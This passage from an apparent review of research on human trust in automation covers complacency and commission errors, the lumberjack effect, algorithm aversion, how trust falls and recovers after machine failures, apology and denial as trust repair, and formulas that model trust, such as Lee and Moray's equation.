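The timing doesn't prove that inattention was the cause, since students who noticed the contradiction may have taken longer because they stopped to examine it. A click also shows only that a reading was on the screen, not that the student looked at it. A second experiment provides more direct evidence. It stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked students what they had seen. Five students had opened all the necessary readings and still followed a wrong diagnosis. Four of them couldn't recall the readings correctly, and three of those four remembered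 a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the flow had been much lower.

Five people are too few to show how common this is. In the earlier experiments by Bahner and colleagues, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had failed to check it properly. People can evidently make the same error whether or not they open the evidence. A record of which files someone opened may therefore overstate how carefully they checked a machine's diagnosis or an AI agent's actions.

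### The dispute over complacency

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, object to the concept of complacency itself. They argue that it is a folk label that seems to explain an error but only renames it. A crew is said to have missed a failure because it was complacent, but the evidence that it was complacent is that it missed the failure. No observation could prove such an explanation wrong, and it can easily become a way to blame the operator after an accident.

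Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) defended trust and several related concepts against criticism from Dekker and his colleagues. They argued that researchers can measure these concepts separately from the performance they are supposed to explain, and that many experiments support the concepts.

The reply works for some uses of the word complacency but not others. Manzey and colleagues measured checking separately from error, so their results could have contradicted the idea that people make commission errors because they fail to check. They largely did, since 11 of the 18 students who made the error had opened everything they needed. A concept that can fail a test this way isn't circular. But an accident report that infers complacency only from a missed warning is open to Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism.

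Manzey and colleagues' experiment does not fully answer Moray and Inagaki's objection. They worked out which readings would settle a diagnosis, but not whether opening them all was worth the student's time. This matters little in their experiment, because the students had instructions to check. In a workplace where nobody has set the right amount of checking, it is safer to report how often people check and how many errors they miss than to call them complacent.

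### The lumberjack effect

If people watch a machine less closely when it does its job well, improving the machine may make its remaining failures harder to handle. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. He claims that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation is right and worsens it when the automation fails, particularly at the first failure. This is partly because people look less at the process the machine controls. They also understand the current state of that process less well because they no longer control it themselves, and over time they lose the skill to take over.

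Wickens and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated robotic arm, based on one that NASA uses to train astronauts. Participants steered the arm past hazards to a target, using three camera views. They did this by hand, with an orange line that marked the correct path, or with an autopilot that followed the line for them. After several hours of practice, the automation worked perfectly for six trials. In the seventh, it used the wrong coordinates, which sent the arm towards a table, and the warning of nearby hazards also failed.

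Performance with the autopilot was the best in the normal trials and the worst when the coordinates were wrong. The orange line helped less in normal trials but barely hurt performance in the failed trial. This pattern fits the lumberjack effect, although the double failure made the last trial an unusually severe test.

The broadest support comes from a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that varied the degree of automation (Onnasch et al., 2014). With more automation, people performed better in routine conditions but worse after a failure. They also had less situation awareness, or knowledge of what is happening in the system and what it means. These drawbacks were most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. Wickens describes the loss of situation awareness as statistically significant but weak, and notes that its correlation with poor performance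 after failures doesn't show that one causes the other.

Individual experiments vary more than the meta-analysis might suggest. When pilots in a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had to deal with ice on an aircraft, wrong information did more harm if the aid also recommended what to do than if it only reported where the ice was. In the life-support experiment, by contrast, the students with the most automated aid made the fewest commission errors. That result doesn't support the lumberjack effect, but it isn't strong evidence against it either, because each group had only 14 students and the differences could easily be chance.

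The same experiment did find some loss of skill when, in a final block, all the students had to work by hand again. Those whose aid had carried out the repairs were slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level within range than they had been at the start, while the other aided students had improved. Manzey and colleagues call this evidence weak, and the difference was significant when they combined the two groups with less automation. The students were still as good at diagnosing faults, even though the aid had also done that for them. They seem to have lost practice only in the part of the job they had completely stopped doing.

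A more serious challenge came from Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), who studied professional operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and didn't find the trade-off. They argued that results from simplified laboratory tasks may not apply to complex work. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that a higher degree of automation hadn't produced the expected benefits in that study, so it wasn't a proper test of whether greater benefits bring greater costs. Their objection is fair, but the effect still has less support from studies of professionals doing realistic work than from studies using laboratory tasks.

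Even where the effect is real, better displays may reduce it. Wickens reports an experiment by Trapsilawati and colleagues on 48 people with experience of air traffic control. An aid recommended manoeuvres to keep aircraft apart, and after a period of perfect advice it recommended one that would put two aircraft in conflict. Half the participants also had a side view of the airspace, because an ordinary radar screen shows it from above, which makes the aircraft's heights hard to picture. Performance fell at the first failure, but much less for those with the side view. They also had better situation awareness and performed slightly better in routine conditions.

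The side view gave participants the information they needed to judge the aid's advice for themselves, while the aid still did the same work. Wickens acknowledges that the experiment didn't include failures of a less automated aid. It therefore can't show whether the display removed the extra harm caused when a highly automated aid fails, or would have helped just as much with any failing aid.

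## Why a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it

A failure that operators notice usually lowers their trust more than a success raises it. Yang and colleagues measured both changes in their picture-recognition experiment, where people rated their trust in the aid after every trial. The table shows the average change in points on a 100-point scale.

| Person's first pick | Aid's recommendation | Person's final answer | Change in trust |
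|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The fairest comparison is between trials that differ only in what the aid recommended. When people were right both before and after the recommendation, a correct one raised trust by 1.2 points and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7. When people were wrong both times, a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.6 points and a wrong one lowered it by 4.2. It took roughly three successes to make up for one failure, so trust would stay level in an aid that was right about three times out of four.

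In this experiment, a failure lowered trust more than a success raised it, even though the aids were wrong in up to 12 of the 40 trials. Operators in earlier experiments saw only one or two failures among dozens of successes, so those failures might have mattered more just because they were rare.

A failure also lowered trust more when it led to a wrong answer. People who had picked the right picture and then received wrong advice lost 5.0 points of trust if they switched to the wrong picture, but 3.7 if they kept their first answer. The aid had made the same mistake in both cases. Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turn out. They find it disconcerting, because the result depended on the person as well as the aid. The difference may not be entirely a bias, though, because people chose when to follow the aid. Those who rejected its advice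 may have trusted it less at that moment and so had less trust to lose.

There was no clear outcome bias when the aid was right. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when the person went on to answer correctly and by 1.6 when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that people protect their self-esteem by giving the aid less credit than it deserves for correcting their mistakes.

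Yang and colleagues call people's tendency to compare the aid with themselves the contrast effect. For example, people give the aid more credit for a success when their own first pick was wrong. The effect may also apply to failures. A failure that led to a wrong final answer lowered trust by 5.0 points if the person's first pick had been right and by 4.2 points if it had been wrong, but the evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.07).

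### What one early failure does

Manzey and colleagues followed the effects of a single failure for longer. In their second experiment, 88 engineering students used the same simulated spacecraft as in the first, but only with the most automated aid. According to *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier paper on the experiment, the students first practised diagnosing faults by hand for about four hours. As before, the aid was always right in training, but the experimenters warned the students to check it.

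The researchers divided the students into four groups of 22. For two groups, the aid misdiagnosed the first fault. Every group then saw a run of either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. The researchers told the students to expect five half-hour blocks so that nobody could predict when the session would really end.

Manzey and colleagues compared trust over time in the two groups with the longer run. Both started with fairly high trust. Among the students whose aid had not failed early, trust rose over the first three blocks, then fell to slightly below its starting level after the wrong diagnosis at the end. Among those who had met an early failure, trust was still clearly down after five correct diagnoses. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the other group's level, and the second failure lowered it again.

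Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 successes to make up for the early failure. The figure is approximate because the students' last rating before the second failure came after 15 successes, but it is far higher than the three or so successes in Yang and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that people in that experiment rated the aid immediately after each trial, which may capture small, brief reactions that a rating every half hour would miss. Their aids also failed so often that another failure was not very surprising. The number of successes needed to offset a failure evidently varies widely, so neither figure is safe to apply to another system.

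The early failure had a more lasting effect on checking than on trust. Students who had experienced it opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for those who hadn't. This difference lasted through all four blocks, even as the first group's trust recovered. That group did not take significantly longer to decide.

Students who had seen the aid fail before were also less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis at the end.

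| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | Errors without an early failure | Errors after an early failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The difference is only just statistically significant. One more error among the students with an early failure would have made it nonsignificant at the usual 5% level. The experiment is therefore encouraging evidence for letting people see a system fail in training, but it isn't enough to say how large the benefit would be.

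It also doesn't support the idea that people become more careless as successes accumulate. Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses made five errors in total, while those who had seen only five correct diagnoses made six. Manzey and colleagues had expected more errors after the longer run. Such small numbers could hide a real effect, or the effect may take longer than two hours to develop.

### Two meanings of a first-failure effect

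The term "first-failure effect" can mean that people lose a lot of trust when they first see a machine fail, or that they handle the first failure badly because they weren't expecting it, as the students did when they confirmed a wrong diagnosis. These should be kept apart because the poor response depends on what people believed before the failure, while they lose trust only after they find out about it. An operator who never learns that a diagnosis was wrong will have responded badly without losing any trust.

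There is fairly good evidence that people respond poorly to a first failure. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, students were over four times as likely to follow a wrong diagnosis if it was the first wrong one they had seen. Research on the lumberjack effect also found that people coped particularly badly with first failures.

The evidence that first failures lower trust more than later ones is much weaker. Manzey and colleagues report that the second failure lowered trust less than the first. But the students who experienced a second failure already trusted the aid less than the other group, so they had less trust to lose. They also rated their trust only after five successes had followed the early failure, so its immediate effect is unclear. Lee and Moray's operators, who experienced two faults 14 trials apart, lost a lot of trust after both. Yang and colleagues compared failures with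 successes, but not early failures with late ones. The first failure may well lower trust the most, partly because trust is often highest just before it, but these experiments don't establish this as a general rule.

### Expectations, evidence and easy mistakes

A failure may lower trust more than a success raises it because people expect machines to be nearly perfect, a finding that *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) attributes to Dzindolet and colleagues (2002). Someone who expects perfection learns little from another success, but a failure contradicts what they believed. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) likewise suggests that people avoid algorithms because they want perfect predictions and have little tolerance for mistakes.

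If this explanation is right, a failure should lower trust more when people have come to expect more of the machine. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in the size of trust changes between people whose aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the experimenters had told everyone that the aid was imperfect, and people who don't expect perfection can't be disappointed in the same way.

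It can also be reasonable to react more strongly to a failure than to a success, because a failure can be better evidence of how reliable an aid is. Suppose an operator thinks an aid is right either 99% or 90% of the time, but doesn't know which. A success is only 1.1 times as likely if the aid is right 99% of the time (0.99/0.90). A failure is 10 times as likely if it is right 90% of the time (0.10/0.01). By Bayes' rule, the operator would need about 24 successes to cancel out one failure, because 1.1²⁴ is about 10. If the two possibilities were 90% and 70%, four or five successes would be enough.

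These numbers are close to the results of the two experiments, but this may be a coincidence, since nobody knows which possibilities the participants had in mind. The calculation does show that a sharp drop in trust can be rational. It also suggests that people who think a machine might be excellent should react most strongly to its failures, but only while they are still unsure how good it is. An operator with 10,000 well-checked cases knows the error rate quite precisely, so one more failure should barely change their opinion.

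The type of mistake may also matter. Manzey and colleagues cite a paper by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) on how trust suffers when automation fails at tasks that operators find easy. An operator who sees an aid miss something obvious may reasonably doubt that it can handle harder cases. The contrast effect for failures is consistent with this, since people who first picked the right picture had probably found it easier to recognise. But the operator's inference can be wrong, because machines and people may find different things hard, and an aid that makes a silly mistake could still be better than its operator at difficult cases.

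### Algorithm aversion

People may also judge machines more harshly than they judge each other. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested this by asking people to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. In the first of five studies, 361 people used application data to forecast how successful business students had been. Some first saw how accurate the model had been on 15 students, some made 15 forecasts of their own and saw how accurate those were, some did both, and a control group saw no results. Everyone then chose whether their pay for the next ten students would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

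People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than they were. The same thing happened in the three other studies that varied what people saw. In the largest, 1,036 participants forecast how American states ranked by number of airline passengers, and the model made about half as much error as they did. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both the model's results and their own saw the model do better.

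Seeing the model's results reduced confidence in it in all four of these studies. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 out of 5 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. Self-confidence averaged 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own results, but it did not differ significantly between all the people who had seen their own results and all those who hadn't.

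Part of this double standard may be leniency towards oneself. In the fourth study, people chose between the model and another participant instead of themselves. Seeing the other person's results did reduce confidence in that person, from 3.11 to 2.79, while seeing the model's results reduced confidence in the model from 3.30 to 2.86. These drops are much closer in size than when people judged themselves against the model. Participants also seemed more willing to bet on the model when its competitor was somebody else, although this compares people in two separate studies.

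Another weakness of the confidence ratings is that Dietvorst and colleagues collected them after people had made their choice. Someone who had just rejected the model might have given it a low rating to justify the decision. This weakens the claim that lost confidence caused the choices, but it doesn't affect the main result about what people chose.

The experiments also don't show how people would react to one error from a machine that is almost always right. In the first study, a forecast earned a dollar if it came within 5 percentiles of a student's true rank. The model would have earned an average of $1.78 on ten forecasts, so it missed this target more than eight times out of ten. People who saw its results therefore mostly saw it miss, whereas the control group knew only that thoughtful analysts had built a sophisticated model. The groups' different choices could reflect the first group's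 more realistic view of the model's accuracy as much as a special dislike of its mistakes. People who chose their own forecasts over the model's still chose poorly, because their own were worse. Dietvorst and colleagues expect that people who saw a model predict every outcome exactly would become more likely to choose it.

The effect varied in strength between tests. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the study of 1,036 people to replicate one with 410, after finding weaker results in some similar earlier studies. In the larger study, people who had seen the model beat them were significantly less likely to choose it than people who hadn't seen its results (p = 0.002), but in the smaller study the difference was not significant (p = 0.111).

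Later work suggests that algorithm aversion is far from universal. In an experiment on investment funds, *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* found that about as many people leaned towards algorithms as away from them, and most fell between the extremes. People with a lower opinion of algorithmic fund managers gave more weight to the algorithms' errors, so the harsh reaction to mistakes seems to be real, but only in some people. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* adds that aversion is often stronger among experts in the field.

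Researchers disagree about what counts as algorithm aversion. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* notes that some use the term only when the algorithm is recognisably the best option, while others apply it to any basic disapproval of an algorithm that might be superior. Two studies can therefore reach opposite conclusions about how common aversion is because they define it differently.

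Whether people use a model also depends on how much control they have over its forecasts. In the 2015 studies, they had to accept either all of the model's forecasts or none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Some people who rejected the model in the earlier studies may have objected more to having no control over its forecasts than to its errors.

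### When errors happen and how serious they are

An error's severity and timing can also affect trust. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025), 364 people watched an AI system classify 14 images. They were asked to imagine they were either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. The system either made no errors or wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point in between. A separate group had rated how severe each possible error was.

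Participants rated their trust once, at the end, on a 5-point scale. Those who saw a severe error on the last image gave the lowest average rating, 2.72, compared with 3.35 for those who saw a mild error there. Severity therefore seems to matter, at least for late errors. This conflicts with a finding by Renier and colleagues (2021), which *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* cites, that people quickly lose trust in algorithms after an error, regardless of its severity.

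A severe error on the last image in the military setting damaged trust the most. Trust in that condition was 0.74 to 0.91 points lower than in several other military conditions, including those with no errors. In the social media setting, trust did not differ significantly between conditions. This doesn't show that the stakes caused the difference, because the overall analysis found no significant effect of setting and each of the 16 conditions had only about 23 people.

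Freel and colleagues checked whether the results depended on including the error-free conditions. Without them, error severity and timing each still had a significant effect, but the evidence that severe errors did extra damage when they came late was weak (p = 0.08).

Late errors may lower trust more than early ones because people give extra weight to recent events, or because there are no later successes to restore trust. The experiment can't separate these explanations because participants rated their trust only at the end. An early error might have caused just as large a drop, followed by a recovery over the next 13 images. One participant said the system had seemed bad when it got the first image wrong, but surprisingly good after it got the rest right. In the military setting, though, some people stayed wary after a severe early error even when everything that followed was correct.

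Research on robots is also divided on whether early or late failures lower trust more. Freel and colleagues cite one experiment in which people lost more trust when a robot failed at the end of a task, and another in which severe errors at the beginning did more damage. There may be no single answer, because an early error can affect trust and checking differently. In Manzey and colleagues' study, students slowly regained their trust after an early failure but kept checking more closely than the others. A trust rating at the end of a session can miss this effect on checking.

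### Distrust of other aids and continued reliance

A failure can reduce trust in machines that didn't fail. Keller and Rice (2010) tested whether people who use several automated aids at once judge each one separately or trust them all to a similar degree, as one system. In a simulated flight task, people behaved towards a perfectly reliable aid much as they did towards unreliable ones, which supports the idea that they treat the aids as one system.

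This kind of generalising makes sense if the aids share a component or a designer, since the same flaw could affect all of them. Otherwise, it leads people to neglect a good aid because of a bad one. Several good aids could also lead people to trust one that doesn't deserve it.

A serious failure doesn't always stop people from relying on a machine. Freel and colleagues cite an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people kept relying on an automatic engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. Freel's group takes this as a sign that trust in machines can be resilient. But people may also keep using a machine they no longer trust if they can't do its work themselves, so continued use is weak evidence that trust has survived unless they had a practical alternative.

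## How trust recovers after a failure

After a failure, trust can recover simply because the machine works well again. The machine or its maker can also try to restore trust, for example by apologizing, and researchers call such attempts trust repair. To find out whether an apology helps, researchers need to know how much trust would have come back without one.

### Recovery through good performance

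Kraus and colleagues (2019) measured trust during simulated motorway drives. The car drove and overtook by itself while the driver played a game on a tablet. Drivers rated their trust on a 7-point scale after each automated stretch. About halfway through, the automation failed for some drivers, and the car gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

The first experiment had 31 drivers and the second had 47. In the second, the researchers told some drivers beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors. These drivers also experienced a malfunction in practice.

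| Group | Before the malfunction | Just after | Next rating | End of the main drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 | 5.99 |
| First experiment, no malfunction | 5.33 | 5.22 | 5.49 | 5.72 |
| Second experiment, malfunction, not informed | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 | 5.96 |
| Second experiment, malfunction, informed | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 | 5.90 |

After a malfunction, trust fell by about half a point among drivers who hadn't been warned, and it was nearly back to its old level by the next rating. By the end, drivers who had experienced a malfunction did not trust the car significantly less than those who hadn't. Drivers who had been warned showed no significant drop, and the warning hadn't noticeably lowered their trust before the drive.

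The evidence that informing drivers helps is thin, because only 12 informed and 11 uninformed drivers experienced the malfunction, and Kraus and colleagues tested each group's pattern separately. The informed drivers had also experienced a malfunction during practice, which might be what helped them. Learning what could cause a malfunction seems to have mattered, though, because drivers in the first experiment had practised with one without that explanation, and their trust still dropped.

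Trust recovered much faster here than in Manzey and colleagues' spacecraft experiment, where it took about 20 successes to make up for one failure. One likely reason is that the car handled its failure safely, while the spacecraft aid gave a wrong diagnosis with no sign of a problem.

Trust may also recover more slowly after repeated interruptions. In the first experiment, the car twice signaled drivers to take over because it had reached its limits. Trust dipped after the first signal and recovered, but it was still down from the second when the experiment ended. Kraus and colleagues couldn't tell whether the damage was lasting or trust needed more time to recover.

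### When a better machine doesn't regain trust

In an experiment at Dalhousie University, trust in an automated aid did not recover even when the aid stopped making mistakes. Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) had people judge whether pictures were mostly blue or mostly orange, which was hard because the split was 51 to 49, and the aid recommended an answer each time. For 53 people, the aid was right 50% of the time in the first 50 trials and improved by 10 percentage points every 50 trials, until it was always right in the last 50. Their trust kept falling over the 300 trials.

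When a question has two possible answers, an aid that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. These people received 75 wrong recommendations before the aid became perfect, whereas the drivers in Kraus and colleagues' study experienced one malfunction in a car that otherwise worked well. But the number of errors can't fully explain the result. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, about three successes made up for one failure. At that rate, trust should have started rising in the fourth block of trials, when the aid was right 80% of the time, or four successes per failure.

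Research from Dalhousie University suggests that people decided early that the colour aid's advice wasn't worth considering and so became less likely to check whether it was getting better. They also received no feedback on whether its answers were right. A driver could see the car overtake safely, but someone who had stopped assessing the colour aid had no way of knowing that it had improved.

In a second experiment, Rittenberg and colleagues gave 49 people an aid that was 70% reliable at first and perfect from the fourth block on. Trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. In the first block, though, these people trusted their aid less than the earlier group had trusted one that was no better than a coin toss, so it is hard to argue that the worse aid made a worse first impression. The result therefore seems to give only limited support to the idea that a very bad start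 does lasting damage, and it doesn't establish 70% as a threshold above which trust can recover.

In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) repeated the original comparison with 80 people and showed them the correct answer after every trial. Trust no longer fell as the aid improved, but it didn't rise either. People whose aid started out perfect and got steadily worse still trusted it more throughout than people whose aid improved. Trust may have kept falling in the original experiment because people couldn't see the aid improving, but that doesn't explain why it failed to recover.

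People can rely more on a machine as it improves even when their trust ratings don't rise. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, had 80 people answer first, then see an automated aid's recommendation and decide whether to change their answer. Trust ratings stayed flat whether the aid improved or got worse. But when the aid disagreed with them, people tended to switch to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. The two trends differed significantly from each other, although neither was significant on its own.

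Even so, these people may not have noticed the change. A perfect aid disagrees with someone only when that person is wrong, and people are probably less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones. They could have switched answers more often because they doubted themselves on the pictures where the aid disagreed.

The participants had to keep working alongside the aid, but recovery can take much longer for operators who can switch a machine off. If 20 successes make up for a failure, an operator who uses the machine every time will regain trust after 20 occasions. One who uses it a tenth of the time will need 200, and one who has stopped using it will never regain trust this way. Similarly, an AI company that suspends an agent's permissions gets no record of how the agent would use them now. One solution is to let the machine keep making recommendations that nobody acts on, and compare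 them with what turns out to be right.

### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

*Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes four common repair strategies and how researchers think they work. An apology expresses regret and encourages people to forgive. A denial rejects responsibility and puts the blame elsewhere. An explanation gives people the reasons for the failure. A promise commits the machine to better performance, which may turn people's attention from the past to the future.

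Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *Three Strikes and you are out!*, compared these strategies in an experiment where 240 people worked with a robot that sometimes made mistakes. After three mistakes, none of the strategies had fully restored people's view of the robot as trustworthy. Esterwood told the University of Michigan that a robot may not get the chance to do better after a mistake, even if it is able to, and Robert added that people may work around it.

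*When Robots Say No* (2025) objects that the robot kept making mistakes, so trust may not have had enough time to recover between them. If so, the experiment is better evidence about a machine that keeps failing than about one that fails, apologises and then works well.

Esterwood and Robert later combined 22 studies, with 3,763 participants in total, that compared some form of trust repair with none. Repair had a statistically significant effect, but Esterwood called it so small that "it's not practically meaningful" (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). Apologies and explanations worked best. Repair may work well in some cases despite the small average effect, but the average gives little reason to expect an apology to make much difference.

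The effects of wording on trust after a failure can be small. In *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?*, about 500 people rated their trust after an AI doctor failed in an online consultation. Trust averaged 3.99 when the AI took the blame and 3.77 when it blamed something else, but this difference accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in ratings. Making the AI seem more human accounted for 1.6%.

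Attempts to repair trust can backfire. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that a denial can be worse than no repair, and that trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler forms of repair. This makes sense because people then have a second failure to hold against the robot.

Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) studied a simulated robot that guided people to a destination. Quinn's *Exploring the Efficacy of Social Trust Repair in Human-Automation Interactions* (2018) reports that the robot's apologies and promises affected whether people relied on it again only when it made them right before people next decided whether to follow it. An apology straight after the failure may have worn off, or been forgotten, by then.

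### Failures of competence and failures of integrity

A machine can fail because it can't do the task well enough, or because its priorities differ from the user's. Researchers call these failures of competence and integrity. Quinn describes research on trust between people in which apologies repaired trust better after failures of competence, and denials repaired it better after failures of integrity.

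Quinn tested whether this was also true of automation. Students played taxi drivers and chose customers with the help of an automated aid called TED. In each of two blocks of 200 trials, TED failed 40 times. In one block, its messages described failures of competence, such as a miscalculated route. In the other, they described conflicts of priorities, such as giving the customer to a driver with a better rating to help the company's reputation. TED apologised to some students after every failure and told others that the failure was not its fault.

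The students rated their trust out of 100 after each block. The table gives the averages for the 65 students in the analysis.

| TED's response | Trust after competence failures | Trust after integrity failures |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 69.7 | 61.6 |
| Denial | 66.8 | 71.2 |

As in the research on people, trust was higher when TED apologised for failures of competence than when it apologised for failures of integrity. When TED denied responsibility, trust did not differ significantly between the two kinds of failure, so only half of the pattern found in people carried over. By apologising for favouring the company, TED also admitted that it might do so again, which may be why that apology helped less.

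TED either apologised or denied responsibility in every group where it failed, so the experiment can't show whether either response repaired any trust, only that their effects depended on the kind of failure. The denials of integrity failures also often blamed the company's rules, so students may have been reacting to who was responsible as much as to the denial itself.

More recent evidence also suggests that trust is harder to repair after a failure of integrity. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025), people took part in a simulated military mission in which a human or robotic partner led the way and warned of danger. After they ran into a hazard, the partner explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk.

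Explaining the error restored people's view of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining the choice restored only their view of its ability. The results were the same for human and robotic partners.

People have good reason to respond this way. A better sensor might prevent the next detection error, but a partner that puts speed ahead of safety will probably do so again whenever the two conflict. Even if the explanation is honest, it may give people a reason to trust the partner less.

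### Restoring trust or restoring calibration

Trust that returns to its old level isn't necessarily well calibrated, because the old level may have been too high. If a robot makes three mistakes in a short session, people may be right to trust it less than they did at the start. Trust repair could therefore have seemed to fail in Esterwood and Robert's experiment because people were learning how reliable the robot was.

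An apology without a fix can raise trust in a machine above what its reliability justifies. Quinn expected apologies to work partly by suggesting that the failure was unlikely to recur. But TED was right 80% of the time in every block, and apologised 40 times in a block without improving. If a machine gives the same apology after every failure, whether or not anyone has fixed the fault, the apology doesn't help users predict how it will perform next time.

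Denials can mislead people too. After integrity failures, students who heard denials trusted TED almost 10 points more on average than those who heard apologies, although TED had failed just as often for both groups. Some of this gap could be due to chance, since the groups were made up of different people. But if a denial persuades someone that a recurring fault was a one-off, they will be less prepared when it happens again.

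A good explanation can improve calibration even if it doesn't raise trust. A driver who knows that white trucks can confuse a car's sensors can watch the road more closely near one and relax elsewhere. Lee and See would call this driver's trust specific. But the explanation must be accurate, and detailed enough for the driver to recognise when the car might fail.

For some people, an apology doesn't seem to be enough to restore trust. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) studied users' responses to different kinds of chatbot apologies. When the chatbot had made something up, about 20% of responses made trust conditional on its future performance, and nearly 18% expressed distrust. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) describes work in which people were more inclined to trust a robot again after an apology if its behaviour also visibly improved.

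After a fix, failures caused by the old fault become weaker evidence of how the machine will perform, but so do earlier successes if the fix altered other parts of the system. An operator who discounts only the failures will trust the new version too much. Operators need to check the new version again, particularly in the situations where the old one failed.

An apology may also affect trust in ways that have little to do with competence. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's apology partly restored trust on construction-style tasks, but it improved people's view of the robot's communication more than their view of its competence. After only two errors, people also became less willing to hand tasks to the robot. If an apology did restore trust quickly, people might drop the extra checks that the students in Manzey and colleagues' study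 kept up after an early failure, and so be more likely to miss the next wrong diagnosis.

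## Formulas that predict trust from a performance record

A formula for trust has to specify exactly how far a failure lowers trust, how quickly trust recovers, and whether a longer record of good performance makes the drop smaller. The formula from Lee and Moray's pasteurizer experiment implies that a longer record makes almost no difference to the drop, while a competing formula from 2020 implies that it makes a large difference.

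### Lee and Moray's equation

Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce the equation with the coefficients that Lee and Moray fitted to their operators' ratings. Multiplied out, it is

$$T_t = 0.570\,T_{t-1} + 0.062\,P_t - 0.013\,P_{t-1} - 0.740\,F_t + 0.296\,F_{t-1}$$

where *T* is trust on the 10-point scale, *t* is the current trial and *t* − 1 is the one before. *P* is the plant's output as a percentage of the best possible. *F* is the size of the fault, coded from 1 to 4 for average errors of 15%, 20%, 30% and 35% in what the pump delivered, and 0 if there was no fault. The general form in Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, also has a random term for influences outside the operator's control.

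Trust changes slowly because 57% of the previous rating carries over. Higher output raises trust, and a fault lowers it. If output stays at 80% with no faults, trust settles at about 9.1. But the equation has no upper limit, and it predicts ratings above 10 for any steady output above 88%.

The effect of an old fault fades quickly. The table shows the effect of a 35% error lasting one trial, first alone and then with an assumed 20-point loss of output in that trial.

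| Trials since the fault | Change in trust from the fault alone | Change with the lost output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.96 | −4.20 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.95 |
| 2 | −0.29 | −0.54 |
| 3 | −0.16 | −0.31 |
| 4 | −0.09 | −0.18 |

If a fault lasts one trial, 17% of the initial drop in trust remains on the next trial. Carry-over alone would leave 57%, but the positive coefficient for the previous trial's fault offsets most of that. A fault that persists lowers trust by about 3 points immediately and about 4.1 points eventually, not counting the effect of any lost output.

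Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding information from two or three trials back didn't improve the fit. He concluded that operators in the experiment used nothing older than the previous trial. Earlier trials still had an indirect effect, because the operators' previous rating already reflected them, but that effect fades. After ten trials, less than half a percent of any earlier difference in trust remains, so the equation predicts the same drop from a fault after 20 good trials as after 2,000.

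Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the equation doesn't explain why trust should be a simple sum of these influences, and that it may apply only to the experiment it came from. Raeth and Reising ran into this problem when they adapted it for combat pilots. They needed a code for complete failure of a decision aid and chose 5, only one step above the code for a 35% error. Lee told them that 5 would more plausibly represent a 45% error. Raeth and Reising also added danger and a longer memory to the model and simulated a three-hour mission, but they had no pilots' ratings to test the predicted trust curves against.

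### Trust as a running tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent trust by a Beta distribution, a probability curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, *a* and *b*. The predicted rating is the mean of the curve:

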